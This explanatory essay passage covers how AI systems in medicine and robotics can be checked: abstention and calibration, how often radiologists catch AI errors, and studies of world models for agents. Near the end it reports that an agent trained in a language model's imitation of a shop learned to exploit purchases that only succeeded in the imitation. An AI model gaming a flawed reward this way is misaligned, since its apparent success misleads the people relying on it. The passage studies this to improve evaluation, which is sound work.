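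Diagnoses are easier to check, but mainly when they are positive. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer within days, and the doctor then doesn't need to know why the system suspected it. But doctors rarely do biopsies on patients whom a system has classified as healthy, so they may not discover the cancers it missed until much later. Treatment choices are even harder to check, because each patient gets one treatment and nobody sees what a different one would have done.

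That leaves trials, which Kapoor and colleagues say take years because of regulations and safety risks. They suggest looking for ways to speed up trials, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. This could help a great deal, but doctors would then have to trust the simulations.

### Declining to answer and asking a person

If nobody can check every answer, a system can refer its least certain cases to a person. Let q be the probability that its answer is right, L the harm done by a wrong answer and C the cost of a referral. The system should answer only if

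(1 − q)L < C.

If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, it should answer only when q is above 99.9%.

This rule requires calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 99.9% confidence are right 99.9% of the time. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 3,000 such answers without a mistake to show that no more than 0.1% are wrong. Calibration, like a bound on the failure rate, may no longer hold if conditions change.

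Even a perfectly calibrated system can be unhelpful. If 95% of patients are healthy, a program that calls every patient healthy with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to examine. In Leban and colleagues' tests, one leading model could judge very accurately when to abstain from a causal question, but most of the others could not, and the models estimated their own uncertainty poorly.

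Many people would accept a compromise in which the system advises and a doctor decides, but this works only if doctors notice the system's mistakes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against letting unexplained systems act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

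People who review an AI system's suggestions often fail to catch its errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%.

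If a system fails at rate p and a reviewer misses a share m of its mistakes, the failure rate after review is p × m, plus any new errors the reviewer adds. A reviewer who misses half the mistakes can reduce a failure rate of 1% to 0.5% at best. To get from 1% to 1 in 100,000, reviewers could miss at most one mistake in a thousand. A second reviewer helps most if the two tend to miss different mistakes.

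Review may also get harder as systems improve. A doctor who checks 20 answers a day from a system that fails once in 1,000 cases will see a mistake about once every 50 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. The tool in Nairobi may have reduced these problems, because clinicians formed their own view of the patient before judging its alerts.

### Building in a model of the world

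Marcus and LeCun would rather improve the system's reasoning. In principle, an explicit causal or world model could help when conditions change, in a way that a record without failures can't. If the model's parts describe separate mechanisms, engineers can test each part and then use the parts in untested combinations, as long as the mechanisms themselves stay the same.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, studied language-model agents that work with connected services, such as an online shop's order, payment, stock and shipping systems. A log may show that payment always comes before shipping without showing whether payment authorises the shipping or a hidden event triggers both. An agent trying to get something shipped needs to know which. Song and Cai show that when a back-door path is open, as when a hidden event triggers both, a world model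 fitted only to such logs will make errors in predicting the effects of interventions, however many such logs it is fitted to.

Researchers found that causal models helped most when the descriptions of an agent's software tools included what each action requires and affects. In dialogue and narrative settings, agents often ignored a plain list of causal links unless a short prompt drew their attention to what mattered.

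Developers can also train the agent itself to predict what will happen after each action. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training works because it improves the agent's predictions. They trained a small language model in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and rewarded it when its prediction resembled what the game showed next. They rewarded a second copy for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third by coin toss.

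| Training | Correct predictions | Success on a single try | Success at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The mismatched training made the model much worse at prediction but almost as good at the tasks as the correct training did. All three trained copies weighed more alternatives before acting and wasted fewer steps repeating themselves, which probably explains much of the improvement. When the agents had to write their own actions instead of choosing from a list, the copy trained on the true targets did worst of the three. The experiments used one small model, but they show that better performance after world-model training does not prove that the agent has learned a better model of the world, or that it uses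 one.

Robots allow a more direct test, because researchers can carry out an action and compare the result with the prediction. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models that generate video. Each model received the opening image of a scene and the exact movements of a robot arm or human hand, then generated a video of what would happen. The researchers compared this video with a recording of the real event. The 335 episodes involved picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. In most of these tasks, about 40% of the attempts failed, so a model that always predicted success would often be wrong.

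In one example, the real gripper closed and missed the fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit. The video looked convincing, so someone judging by appearance would not have noticed the error. All the models tracked the arm or hand better than the objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the robot arm but only 45.4 for the objects. The models' overall scores fell as the episodes went on. Even GE-Sim 2.0, the best overall, dropped from 73.9 over the first 30 seconds to 63.3 over the full two minutes. Its lead over the next best model shrank from 20 points to 7 on a robot less like the one in its original training data.

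The training data may explain the missed fruit. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) points out that such data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. An operator normally closes the gripper only when it is in the right place, so in the data, lifting nearly always follows closing. A model can learn this correlation without learning that the grip depends on the gripper's position, just as a program could learn from the hospital's records without accounting for stone size. *Beyond the Happy Path* compared five models with a forecast that nothing moves. The best model's errors in predicting how objects move were only 10.4% smaller than that forecast's, and two models did worse.

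Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to make a world model less likely to predict success for robot movements that fail. They altered successful sequences of movements (for example by opening the gripper too early), carried them out and trained the model on the results. On one group of simulated tasks, the share of failing sequences that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. Training on new failures from the robot's ordinary attempts helped much less. A likely reason is that comparing an altered sequence with the successful original shows what difference the alteration made.

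A single score would have been misleading here too. One trained model wrongly rated 38% of successful sequences as failures, up from 31%. On another group of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures.

Engineers can instead write the physics into a simulator by hand, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026), a video model follows an explicit simulator of the objects. The simulator's grasps match the real ones in only about 70% of episodes.

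A world model can also become less accurate when an agent trains in it. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, using a mock online shop called WebShop. They trained one agent in the shop and another in a language model's imitation of it. After 120 rounds of training, the first agent bought exactly the right item 65.0% of the time and the second 51.5%. Training had rewarded the second agent for purchases that worked only in the imitation. These false successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts after 30 rounds to 131 after 75.

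The agent's new behaviour exposed more errors in the imitation, which had not changed. A test of a world model can therefore become outdated as soon as an agent starts learning from the model. But an imperfect model can still be useful if somebody keeps checking it against the real thing. The best agent in Mao's main comparison trained for 30 rounds in the shop, then split its practice evenly between the shop and the imitation. After 150 rounds it succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% for an agent trained only in the shop and 56.5% for one trained only in the imitation.
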